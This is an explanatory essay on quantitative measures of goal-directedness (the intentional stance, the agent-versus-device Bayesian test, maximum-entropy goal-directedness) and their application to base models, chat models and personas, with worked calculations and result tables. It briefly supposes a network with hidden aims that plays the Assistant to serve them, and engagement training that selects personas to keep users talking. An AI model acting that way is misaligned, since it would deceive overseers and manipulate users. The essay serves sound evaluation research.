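# Quantitative measures of goal-directedness applied to predictive models

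## What is being measured, and in which models

Goal-directedness is the degree to which pursuing a goal explains a system's behaviour. People often judge it informally, as when someone says that a dog is trying to open a gate. Several researchers have proposed formulas to measure it, mostly for small artificial agents, such as programs that move around a grid and collect rewards.

Goal-directedness is harder to measure in language models. Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), a task with no obvious goal. Whether we can measure how far a model that only predicts text pursues goals matters for AI safety because, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), many of the risks people associate with advanced AI come from goal-directed behaviour. Researchers have computed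 few of the proposed measures on language models, so much of any answer has to come from the measures' definitions, and some of it is untested.

### One set of weights, many characters

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text. A chat model is a base model trained further to answer users as an assistant. A persona is a character that a model produces in response to its prompt or later training.

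*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was given the start of a story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job. In the model's continuation, David, who has been after the same job for months, sends a lukewarm reference and spoils her chances. If the same model were instead given a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant, ending just after the person asks for a poem, the most likely continuation would be a poem. The weights are the same in both cases, but the first text follows a man undermining a rival and the second follows a character who does what people ask.

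David has a goal in the sense that any character in a story has one. Whether the model's weights have a goal is a separate question. Marks and colleagues think it is fraught to ascribe beliefs or goals to a language model but sensible to ascribe them to the characters in its text.

Chat models are harder to classify, because further training makes one persona, the Assistant, appear by default. Marks and colleagues hold that this training mostly refines a character the base model could already produce. They leave open whether all goal pursuit belongs to that character. On one view, the underlying network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to serve them. On the opposite view, the network resembles a simulation engine, and every goal belongs to a simulated character. In an intermediate case, training for user engagement adds a crude mechanism that selects whichever persona keeps the user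 talking. The whole system would then pursue engagement even if no persona did.

A chat model can also revert to plain prediction. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file, filling in the file's metadata instead of writing a poem.

Anyone measuring goal-directedness has to specify the system first. It might be the base model over all prompts, the chat model over all prompts, or a persona, meaning the model's behaviour on only the prompts that set up that character. A high score for one persona, such as David, would be very weak evidence about the base model as a whole.

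### The claim that predictors are goal agnostic

*FAQ*, an online essay in question-and-answer form, makes a claim about base models that is definite enough to be worth testing. The essay calls a system goal agnostic if it meets two conditions. First, there must be only a negligible chance that a random sample of its behaviour is a dangerously capable optimiser that has preferences about the outside world and resists correction. Negligible here means something like the odds of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash. Second, the system cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about states of the outside world, and is best described by a utility function that depends only on which output follows which input.

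The word "unconditional" matters most here. The *FAQ* illustrates it with two bots joined by a switch, one that does nothing and one that produces the most harmful outputs it can. Turning on the combined machine does not by itself start anything with goals for the world, so the machine meets the condition about preferences. However, it fails the condition about random samples, and it is obviously dangerous. On this account, a language model resembles such a machine with an enormous number of switch positions, and the prompt sets the switch. Given the record of a strong chess game, the model will produce strong moves, and one can usefully say that the simulated player prefers some board positions to others. The model as a whole has no such preference, since a different prompt could have produced a recipe instead.

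The author argues that training favours goal-agnostic predictors, starting with the example of a predictor trained on both ordinary chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces carries over into an ordinary game, the prediction gets worse, and training weakens the preference in that context. The remaining preferences depend on which game is being played. As the training data expands to include other games, other skill levels, the rest of human writing and the output of arbitrary programs, the set of preferences common to everything the model must predict shrinks towards nothing. The author offers no proof and reports no measurement of a trained model, treats whether current systems are goal agnostic at all as an open question, and writes that experimental evidence against goal agnosticism "would be a huge update".

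The *FAQ* says the property is not binary, although the requirement about unconditional preferences is yes-or-no. Some systems that fail this requirement may come close enough to be useful in the same way, "negligible" is not a single number, and systems will differ in how easily a user can call up a dangerous character. The *FAQ* places the chat models of 2023, such as Claude 2, slightly off the ideal because their further training may have built in some of the assistant's values, so that these no longer depend on a prompt.

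A yes-or-no test cannot register a slight divergence. With a graded measure, one could score a base model and the chat model made from it, then see whether the score rises, by how much, and with respect to what. The author roughly expects a base model to score close to zero over all prompts, a chat model to score a little higher, and a single persona possibly to score much higher. A base model that scored high with respect to some feature of the outside world, whatever the prompt, would be the contrary evidence the author is looking for.

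### Goals as a way of predicting

Several of the measures build on an idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physics. The second is to assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when someone glances at an alarm clock and knows when it will ring. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

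Dennett then holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds of a system "whatever its innards", which is useful for studying neural networks whose internal workings nobody can yet read. Predictive success also comes in degrees. A chess player usually has very many legal moves, and assuming that the player wants to win narrows them to perhaps half a dozen without singling one out.

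But a prediction has to be better than some other prediction. Dennett considers the objection that Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from particle physics would not need to talk about what the stockbroker wants. He replies that they would miss a real pattern. Indefinitely many finger movements would have placed the same order for 500 shares, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires groups them together.

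Anyone who has a language model's weights can run the model to get its exact next-token probabilities, so no hypothesis about its goals can predict them more accurately. A measure can therefore favor a goal hypothesis only for being much shorter than the weights or for predicting better than a weaker alternative, such as blind guessing. The measures differ largely in which alternative they compare the hypothesis with.

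### Policies, utilities and nats

A toy model can illustrate the remaining terms. It is given one prompt, "The coin came up", and has two possible next tokens, "heads" and "tails". A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the only situation is the prompt, the actions are the two tokens, and the policy is 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the system is supposed to favour. If printing heads has utility 1 and printing tails has utility 0, the model's expected utility is 0.8.

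To score a prediction, take the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to what actually happened. This log-probability is zero for a certainty that comes true, and it falls further below zero the less likely the prediction made the event. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A forecaster who always says 50–50 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69 every time. One who says 80–20 scores −0.22 when heads comes and −1.61 when tails comes, which averages out at

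0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −0.50 nats.

No forecast does better on average against this policy. The same figure without the minus sign is the policy's entropy, 0.50 nats, which measures how unpredictable the policy is. With two options, entropy ranges from zero, for a policy that always prints heads, to 0.69 nats, for an even split.

If the hypothesis "the toy favours heads" means heads four times in five, it beats blind guessing by −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. If it means near-perfect pursuit of heads, so that the forecaster puts 99% on heads, the average drops to −0.93, which is worse than guessing because each tails lowers the average so much. A sensible measure therefore has to allow for imperfect pursuit of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is a margin over chance of this kind. It gives the same 0.19 for a mouse that walks towards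 its cheese with probability 0.8, and 0.69 for a mouse that always does.

### Every policy maximises some utility function

The toy model's score of 0.19 nats is doubtful evidence of a goal, because the model may only have learned the 80–20 split from records of a biased coin. The utility function that rewards printing heads was chosen to fit what the policy already does.

That trick works on any system. A system that always acts the same way after the same history perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the action it would take and 0 to every other action. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. For a system with some randomness, we can set the utility of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. If we then assume that the system picks actions with probability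 proportional to *e* raised to the utility, the prediction reproduces the policy exactly. (In the toy example, a utility of ln 4 for heads and 0 for tails also works, since it gives odds of 4 to 1.) The same method fits a base model perfectly, token by token and context by context, without revealing anything about goals.

Dennett illustrates the difficulty with a lectern. If we suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He answers that we already knew this and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance added no predictive power.

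The same problem applies to goal agnosticism. A printed token is an event in the world, and a fixed ranking of whole histories, prompt and answer together, can encode any pattern of conditional behaviour. If such a ranking counts as an unconditional preference, the condition against unconditional preferences excludes every system. Conversely, the *FAQ* concedes that one can write a purely conditional utility function for any agent, so having one doesn't show that an agent is goal agnostic. A footnote there adds that the conditional description should be among the simplest available. That seems the right repair, but it changes the question from whether a description exists to how good and how short it is, which is again a matter of degree.

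Existing measures block the trick in different ways. One way is to give every candidate goal a prior probability. A goal tailored to one policy gets such a low prior that it can remain improbable even if it fits the behaviour perfectly. The Bayesian comparison between treating a system as an agent and treating it as a device relies on this.

With MEG, one can instead restrict the target variables, the features of the world over which a candidate utility function is defined, to exclude the system's own actions. In the toy example, suppose the target is how a real coin landed. Printing "heads" does not change how the coin landed, so no utility function over the coin favours either token, and the 0.19 nats fall to zero. MacDermott and colleagues remark, for a related reason, that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

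A complexity penalty counts the bits needed to write down the goal. The tailor-made utility function for a base model is a table of everything the model would do, which takes about as many bits to write down as the model itself.

Researchers still have to choose the prior, the target variables or the language in which to count bits. For language models, the target variables seem the most awkward to choose, because a base model's immediate effect on the world is almost entirely text.

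## Comparing agent and device hypotheses with Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) supplied a formula, which Dennett had not, for deciding when talk of goals predicts a system's behavior better than the alternatives. An observer records the system's inputs and outputs, then calculates how probable that record would be under two hypotheses. The device hypothesis is that the system is best described as a direct map from inputs to outputs, and the agent hypothesis is that it is best described as approximately pursuing a goal. Bayes' rule turns these two probabilities into the probability that the system is an agent.

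### The two mixtures

The observer does not know in advance which device or which goal to try, so each hypothesis is a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates:

P(outputs | device) = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | d)

P(outputs | agent) = Σ w(u) × P(outputs | u)

Here d runs over rules for turning inputs into outputs, u runs over utility functions, and the weights w are prior probabilities that add up to 1 within each mixture. A long list of candidates can make a mixture's predictions worse. With a thousand equally weighted goals, the right one starts with a weight of 1/1000, so the mixture can predict up to ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats worse than someone who knew the goal from the start.

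Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal prior probability, so

P(agent | outputs) = P(outputs | agent) / [P(outputs | agent) + P(outputs | device)].

Negative log-likelihoods are easier to work with. They are the log-probabilities from the previous section with the sign flipped, so lower is better. The difference between the two hypotheses' values gives the odds. A difference of 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1 in favor of the hypothesis with the lower value.

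Agents make mistakes, so each one has an error rate, ε. At every step it takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, choosing evenly if several tie, and otherwise it picks evenly among the remaining actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, call this an ε-greedy policy. The observer does not know ε either, but if every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average over all of them has a closed form. Suppose the system acts T times with A actions available, and H of its choices are among the best for goal u. Then

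P(outputs | u) = [product of 1/k over the H best choices] × [product of 1/(A − k) over the other T − H] × 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, H)],

where k is the number of tied best actions at that step and C(T, H) is the number of ways to pick H steps out of T.

Suppose a walker makes 20 moves on a grid with four directions, one of which is best at each step. Under blind guessing, the negative log probability of its moves is 20 × ln 4 = 27.7 nats. Under the agent hypothesis, it is ln 21 = 3.0 nats if the walker takes the best direction every time, 18.2 if it does so 15 times, and 29.2 if it does so 5 times, the chance rate. Lower values mean a better fit, so the agent hypothesis fits better than guessing in the first two cases but not the third. It also fits better when the walker never takes the best direction, at 25.0 nats, because the prior gives an ε near 1 as much weight as an ε near 0. Steadily avoiding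 a place therefore counts slightly in favour of the hypothesis that the walker is trying to get there.

### Walks on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's path themselves, so they knew what kind of behaviour it showed. The agent mixture has four goals, one per balloon, each with a weight of a quarter. They found the best moves towards each balloon by solving the maze.

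The devices are purely reactive. Each responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The mixture allows for noise around these rules and updates its predictions after each move. In a new context, it gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the same move follows all *n* visits to a context, the probability of that run is 6 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)]. For six visits this is 1/84, a surprisal of 4.4 nats.

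The table gives the negative log-likelihoods and the resulting margins in nats.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Favoured, and by how much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 19.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 25.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 6.9 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 11.5 |
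| Changing balloons midway, with a switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 34.2 |
| The same path without the switching prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, 27.7 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 2.5 |

(For the wall-follower, the paper prints a posterior that corresponds to 17.24 nats, which does not match its own likelihoods. The margin above comes from the likelihoods.)

The device mixture predicts circling well because a loop around four cells involves only four contexts, each followed by the same turn every time. Over six or seven visits to each context, its total log loss is about 18 nats. Uniform random guessing over 25 steps would have a loss of 34.7 nats, so the agent mixture, at 37.48, does worse than guessing.

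The result for the slow route is more surprising, because the triangle takes 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, yet the margin in favour of agency is larger than for the triangle that goes straight to its target. The margin is a running total over the whole record, so a long, wasteful pursuit can leave the observer more certain than a short, efficient one. The posterior is therefore a poor measure of the *degree* of goal-directedness. It expresses how confident the observer should be that the system is pursuing some goal, given these two lists of candidates, and it can approach 1 even for a system that pursues its goal badly.

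Random movement reveals another limitation of the test. Neither mixture predicts it better than blind guessing, which has a log loss of 138.6 nats over 100 steps, yet the posterior probability of a device is still 92%. The calculation assumes that one of the two mixtures is right, so it can't show that both are poor explanations. Anyone using the test should therefore report both likelihoods and the likelihood under blind guessing alongside the posterior. MEG, in contrast, uses chance as its baseline.

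The two rows for changing balloons come from the same path. The triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. If an agent must have one goal for the whole record, about half of this path looks like error, and the result strongly favours the device hypothesis. The switching prior allows the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so changes become less likely the longer the record runs. A change at step 20 lowers the log-probability of the path under the agent hypothesis by about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 nats, much less than a long stretch of moves in the wrong direction would. (To combine switching with unknown error rates, Orseau and colleagues replace the closed form with 50 fixed values of ε.) Including agents that can change goals moves the result by 62 nats, from near-certainty of a device to near-certainty of an agent.

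### Reactive systems that count as agents

The calculation does not refer to what happens inside the system. A system counts as an agent if a goal predicts its behaviour better than the device hypothesis does, after allowing for the priors, even if it does no planning or search and has no stored goal.

Orseau and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat and a go program. One can describe the thermostat as a device ("if temperature is below the command, start heating") or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the command. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, is as reactive as the thermostat. It maps a board position to a move without looking ahead, yet it plays at a high level. Describing it as an agent that wants to win at go is far simpler than describing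 it as a device, which mostly requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, so simplicity strongly favors the agent description.

By contrast, *Discovering Agents* (2022) counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour on learning that its actions had different consequences. An existing thermostat would not adapt, so it is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with the process that designed it is. The same is true of most policies trained by reinforcement learning, because their weights no longer change. A language model with frozen weights is harder to classify, since a user can describe changed consequences in the prompt and the model may then act differently. Orseau and colleagues' definition avoids this difficulty because it only considers which description predicts the outputs better for its length.

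### When the devices include the agents

The two hypotheses are distinct in the grid because no rule about the next cell can plan a route through a maze. Orseau and colleagues also consider the most general device mixture, which contains every computable rule and gives a rule of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. This universal prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. If some computable rule describes the system, the mixture's total loss exceeds that rule's by at most a fixed amount, the logarithm of 1 over the rule's weight.

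Planning is computable, so the devices include an interpreter, a program that reads in a goal, works out the best action and prints it. If the interpreter takes *c* bits, then an agent with an *n*-bit goal is also a device of *c* + *n* bits. If the agent mixture weights goals by length, as the device mixture weights programs, then the device mixture gives any record at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the agent mixture gives it. The odds in favour of agency can therefore never exceed 2ᶜ to 1, however long the observer watches. This limit depends on the programming language used to measure length. In a language with a built-in planner, *c* might be only a few bits, and no record could then give more than weak odds in favour of agency.

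Orseau and colleagues suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes computing time. Planning is slow, so a device that imitates an agent receives a large penalty. This creates the reverse problem, because the agent hypothesis is still not penalized for its planning, and if devices can be rewritten as agents, everything may start to look like an agent. They propose to compensate by penalizing agents more, for instance by doubling the penalty for a goal's length. The grid experiments use neither the speed prior nor this correction, so how well the correction works remains unknown.

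### What a test on a language model would need

No published work appears to have applied this test to a language model. Xu and Rivera (2024) note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tried it only on small gridworlds. Applying it to text requires several choices that were trivial in a gridworld.

It makes more sense to count whole decisions as actions, such as a chess move or whether David recommends Linda, than to count individual tokens, because goals seldom determine exact wording. If David wants the vice-president's job, we can predict that he will give Linda a lukewarm reference, but not how its first sentence will read. Suppose actions were tokens, the vocabulary had 50,000 of them, one was best for the goal, and ε was 0.2. Every other token would then have a probability of 0.2/49,999, and the agent hypothesis would lose 12.4 nats each time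 the model printed one. A rule that predicts ordinary English would lose far less. When actions are whole decisions, each story may contain only one of interest, so it makes sense to sample many continuations.

Spreading errors evenly is also too crude for language models. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fit a utility function to models' choices in economic games. They jointly estimate how far the model discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, whether it tends to repeat its last action, and how often it chooses without regard to the outcome. They worry that an observer who assumes a model pursues its goals perfectly will mistake its reasoning errors for preferences. Orseau and colleagues would assign a tendency to repeat the last action to a device, so a realistic agent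 hypothesis for a language model will probably include some device-like behavior.

Someone then has to list the goals and have a way of finding the best action for each. This is possible for solving a maze, and a chess engine comes close for winning at chess, but nobody can compute the best next sentence for a goal like keeping the user talking.

A very broad list of goals would also include the tailor-made goals of the previous section. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that any deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and beliefs about the environment. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and name Orseau and colleagues' test as an approach that has to overcome it. A language model that always prints its most probable token is deterministic, so it is uniquely optimal for some such combination, but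 the same model is not uniquely optimal for any goal when it samples at random from its probabilities. It seems strange for agency to depend on a decoding setting that users can change, and only a prior against contrived goals keeps such cases from affecting the comparison.

### One more device can reverse the verdict

For a base model, the comparison depends most on whether the list of devices includes the rule "continues text like its training data". A calculation with chess shows how much including this rule changes the result.

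Suppose a language model has continued the records of chess games between ordinary players, and that it plays just as people do. This is plausible, since *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 matched 53.7% of the moves people made. Suppose also that an observer has seen 100 of the model's moves and, for simplicity, that every position has 30 legal moves.

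The agent hypothesis is that the model wants to win, and the best move is the one a strong engine would choose. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that versions of the engine Leela agreed with human players at most 46% of the time. With 46 hits in 100, the closed form gives 252.9 nats.

The device hypothesis first uses reactive tables like the ones in the grid, with each board position as a context. If no position comes up twice, the table's predictions never improve, and every move has a log loss of ln 30, for a total of 340.1 nats. The agent hypothesis is ahead by 87 nats, an overwhelming margin.

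The observer can also consider a device that imitates human players. The imitation model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* predicts 55.7% of human moves. If the device predicts 56 of 100 moves correctly and errors are treated as before, its negative log-likelihood is 218.8 nats. Even if the observer gives the imitation rule a prior weight of one in a million, which adds 13.8 nats, the same moves now favor the device hypothesis by 20 nats, or hundreds of millions to one.

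The percentages come from different collections of games, so the exact margins mean little. The reversal is still robust, because a gap of ten percentage points in accuracy adds up quickly over 100 moves. An advocate of the agent hypothesis could reply that the goal is to win with the skill and blind spots of an ordinary player. In the chess research, adding a search for good moves to the imitation model raised its accuracy very slightly, from 55.7% to 55.9%. But this version of the agent hypothesis contains the imitation model as a part, and the imitation model already contains much of what the goal would predict, because it learned from people who were trying to win. This overlap is the interpreter problem again, with a trained network in place of the interpreter.

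The result depends on the prior probability assigned to the imitation rule. If the observer has to describe the rule as a network with seven billion 16-bit weights, the description takes 112 billion bits, and any tolerable goal hypothesis will have a higher posterior probability given a record of reasonable length, as in the AlphaGo argument. If the observer already has the training data, "continues text like this" is a short description. Orseau and colleagues allow the prior to depend on an observer's background knowledge, and for a base model the short description seems fairer, since it describes what the model was trained to do. Over all prompts, the test would then almost certainly classify a base model as a device. This conclusion follows from the definitions and from how base models are trained, but nobody has tested it experimentally.

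Prompts that show a game between two beginners would be much more informative than prompts that show a game between two strong players. Imitation and the desire to win both predict good moves after strong play, but only imitation predicts blunders after weak play. If a base model played well after a beginner's opening, that would support the agent hypothesis.

Chat models and personas are less clear cases. Further training moves a chat model away from imitating existing text, so the imitation rule fits less well, and a replacement such as "answers as its trainers would have approved" already sounds like a goal. With a persona, the two hypotheses may assign nearly the same probability to the character's decisions, because a good imitation of a scheming colleague also schemes. The posterior then stays near the prior of one half.

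The probability depends on which agent and device hypotheses the observer lists. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because any such number measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

### The nearest experiments on language models

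*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an agent–device comparison. In the study, chat models acted as teachers. A learner moves down through a network of points that carry rewards, but does not know all the connections. The model is given the whole network and the learner's path, and may reveal one connection to help the learner do better next time.

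The researchers then fitted rival explanations to each model's choices. In the goal-based explanation, the model acts as a teacher that works out which connections the learner probably lacks and reveals the one that would raise the learner's reward most. One rival is a rule of thumb that picks the connection whose two ends carry the largest rewards, regardless of what the learner knows. Each explanation assigns a score U to every connection and predicts choices with probability proportional to *e* raised to βU, where β sets how closely the choices follow the scores. This handles errors better than ε-greedy because it gives near-misses a higher probability than absurd choices. The researchers compared the explanations using the Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation to the kind of likelihood comparison that Orseau and colleagues make, with a penalty for each fitted parameter.

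The goal-based teacher explained most models best over 40 trials. For some, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Haiku 4.5, the best explanation varied between runs. The researchers then used test networks on which the reward rule leads to bad advice, so that the explanations made different predictions. The goal-based teacher still fitted better overall.

This is good evidence that the models' choices follow the goal more closely than they follow a few simple rules. But the prompt supplied the goal by asking the model to help the student maximise points. The device hypotheses also did not include one that continues the conversation as a competent teacher in the training data would. As in the chess example, such a device might have predicted the choices just as well.

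*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests the other half of Dennett's strategy, the attribution of beliefs. Smolin and Wilder give a model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and infer a single degree of belief from some of the answers. For the most capable models, that number ranks the remaining answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time (chance is 50%), but it does much worse for weaker models. Letting the inferred state have two dimensions instead of one brought no detectable improvement. The study again compares the belief hypothesis only with chance and with more flexible versions of itself. It does not test the hypothesis that the model is a device for continuing text, and such a device could also be expected to answer consistently if it was trained on the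 writing of people with fairly consistent beliefs.

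## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), introduced by MacDermott and colleagues, is the number of nats by which the hypothesis "this system pursues this goal, at some level of skill" predicts the system's choices better than chance does. Because chance is the only alternative, MEG avoids a problem with comparing agents to devices, which requires a list of devices and can give the opposite result when one is added. MEG needs no prior over goals, but somebody has to choose the goal, or at least the features of the world that the goal may concern. For a language model, the score depends almost entirely on that choice.

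### A mouse at every level of skill

The running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with a piece of cheese to its left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and walks left or right. The causal diagram has three variables: the cheese's position (S), the mouse's movement (D), and whether the mouse gets the cheese (T). An arrow runs from S to D because the mouse reacts to the cheese's position. Arrows also run from S and D to T, because both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese. No arrow runs from D to S, because walking does not move the cheese.

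If an observer suspects that the mouse has a goal, they label D as a decision and add a utility that depends on T, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. This utility is a hypothesis tested only by how well it predicts D, so the observer doesn't have to believe that any such number exists inside the mouse.

The prediction also needs an assumption about skill, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. MacDermott and colleagues cover every level of skill at once. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, they take the highest-entropy policy that attains exactly that much. This policy gets the cheese that often and is otherwise as random as possible, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond a goal and a success rate. MEG takes whichever of these maximum-entropy policies, *m*, best predicts the real policy, π, and subtracts the score of blind guessing:

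MEG(π) = max over *m* of E_π [ Σ ( ln *m*(d | s) − ln(1/A) ) ]

The sum is over the system's decisions, d is the action it takes in situation s, A is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the system's actual behavior.

A mouse that walks towards the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. (The paper labels this policy 0.8, its probability of success, but reports the correct score.) The most random policy with a utility of 0.6 also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so it beats guessing by 0.19 nats, as in the coin example. For a mouse that always walks to the cheese, the prediction is perfect and beats guessing by the full 0.69 nats.

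Suppose a second mouse always succeeds when the cheese is on the left and succeeds 60% of the time when it is on the right. Its expected utility is again 0.6, and its score is again 0.19. Its behaviour is more regular than the first mouse's, but this doesn't raise its score because wanting cheese does not explain the extra regularity. In general, MEG towards a known utility function equals the entropy of blind guessing minus the highest entropy that a policy could have with the same expected utility, so it depends only on how well the system does.

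### Fitting the rationality parameter

For a single choice, the maximum-entropy policies all follow the choice rule from the teaching study, with expected utility as the score:

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect after doing d in situation s, and the sum runs over all available actions d′. MacDermott and colleagues call such a policy soft-optimal. The number β is its rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is random, at large β it nearly always takes the best action, and at negative β it favours the worst. For the mouse, the odds of walking towards the cheese are *e* raised to 2β, which makes 4 to 1 when β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

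A computer can find the right β by gradient ascent on the accuracy curve, whose slope is the real policy's expected utility minus the soft-optimal policy's. At β = 0, the real mouse's expected utility is 0.6 and the soft-optimal mouse's is 0, so the slope is 0.6. Adding the slope to β gives β = 0.6, where the soft-optimal mouse's utility is 0.54 and the slope is 0.06. Two more steps take β to 0.66 and 0.68, and it settles at 0.69. The curve has a single peak, so gradient ascent can't get stuck at a lower one. For a mouse that never fails, β grows without limit and the score approaches 0.69 but never reaches it.

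When a system makes a series of choices, the value of each choice depends on later ones, which an imperfect system will also make imperfectly. The method therefore works backwards from the last step. The value Q of an earlier action is its immediate utility plus the expected "soft maximum" of the values at the next step, (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ). If the next step offers two actions worth 1 and 0, the soft maximum is 1.31 at β = 1 and almost 1 at β = 10. The excess over 1 comes from a bonus for randomness. After each backward pass, the algorithm compares the two expected utilities, adjusts β and repeats.

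MacDermott and colleagues adapted this approach from Brian Ziebart's work on inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a system's behaviour to infer what it is optimising. Ziebart's method finds the goal that best fits the behaviour, while MEG measures how well a goal fits.

### What follows from the definition

Multiplying a utility function by a constant, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the score. This matters because the units of utility are arbitrary. If β stayed fixed at 1, doubling the cheese payoffs would improve the prediction for the mouse that never fails from −0.13 to −0.018 nats, even though the mouse's behavior is the same. It would also worsen the prediction for the 80% mouse from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than blind guessing. With MEG, β halves when the payoffs double, so the prediction stays the same.

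The score ranges from zero, for a random policy, to the sum of ln A over all decisions. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal one. If two of four directions are equally good at every step, an optimal walker scores ln(4/2) = 0.69 nats per step instead of ln 4 = 1.39, because choosing at random between the two good directions would do just as well.

The constant β can also be negative. A mouse that walks away from the cheese with probability 0.8 has β = −0.69 and also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since avoiding cheese so reliably is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it. In a footnote, they suggest making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than random. Reliable success and reliable failure score the same only when failing takes as much precision as succeeding. If only one of 50,000 tokens is right, a model that always prints it scores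 10.8 nats, while a model that always prints a wrong one, with its errors spread evenly, scores about 0.00002 nats.

If the system can't affect the target, the score is zero. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that utility is uniformly random guessing, which is also the baseline the score is measured against.

MacDermott and colleagues' last theorem concerns what they call pseudo-terminal goals. If a system's decisions influence a later variable only through a set of intermediate variables, so that the decisions give no further information about the later variable once the intermediate values are known, then the system's goal-directedness score is at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the later one. The proof assigns each intermediate state the utility expected to follow from it, which turns any goal for next week into a goal for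 tomorrow that predicts the same behaviour. An evaluator worried about long-term goals can therefore look for evidence in nearer-term variables. However, a high score for tomorrow can't show whether the system values tomorrow's outcome for its own sake.

### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one square further up than its chosen move would. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 at each cliff square and −1 at every other square.

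Each policy received two scores. The first is its maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) towards the environment's own reward. The second, for when the observer doesn't know the goal, is the highest MEG towards any utility function over the agent's position. Trying every such function is impossible, so a small neural network represented the utility function, and gradient ascent adjusted the network together with the rationality parameter β. This search can miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound on the second score. The table gives both scores in nats, totalled over an episode.

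| Policy | Towards the environment's reward | Towards the best goal found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal, goal 1 square long | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal 2 squares long | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal 3 squares long | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal 4 squares long | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| ε = 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| ε = 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

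In the top four rows, the agent plays perfectly and only the size of the goal changes. A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The goal-directedness score with respect to the reward falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly at four. The paper's discussion doesn't mention this rise.

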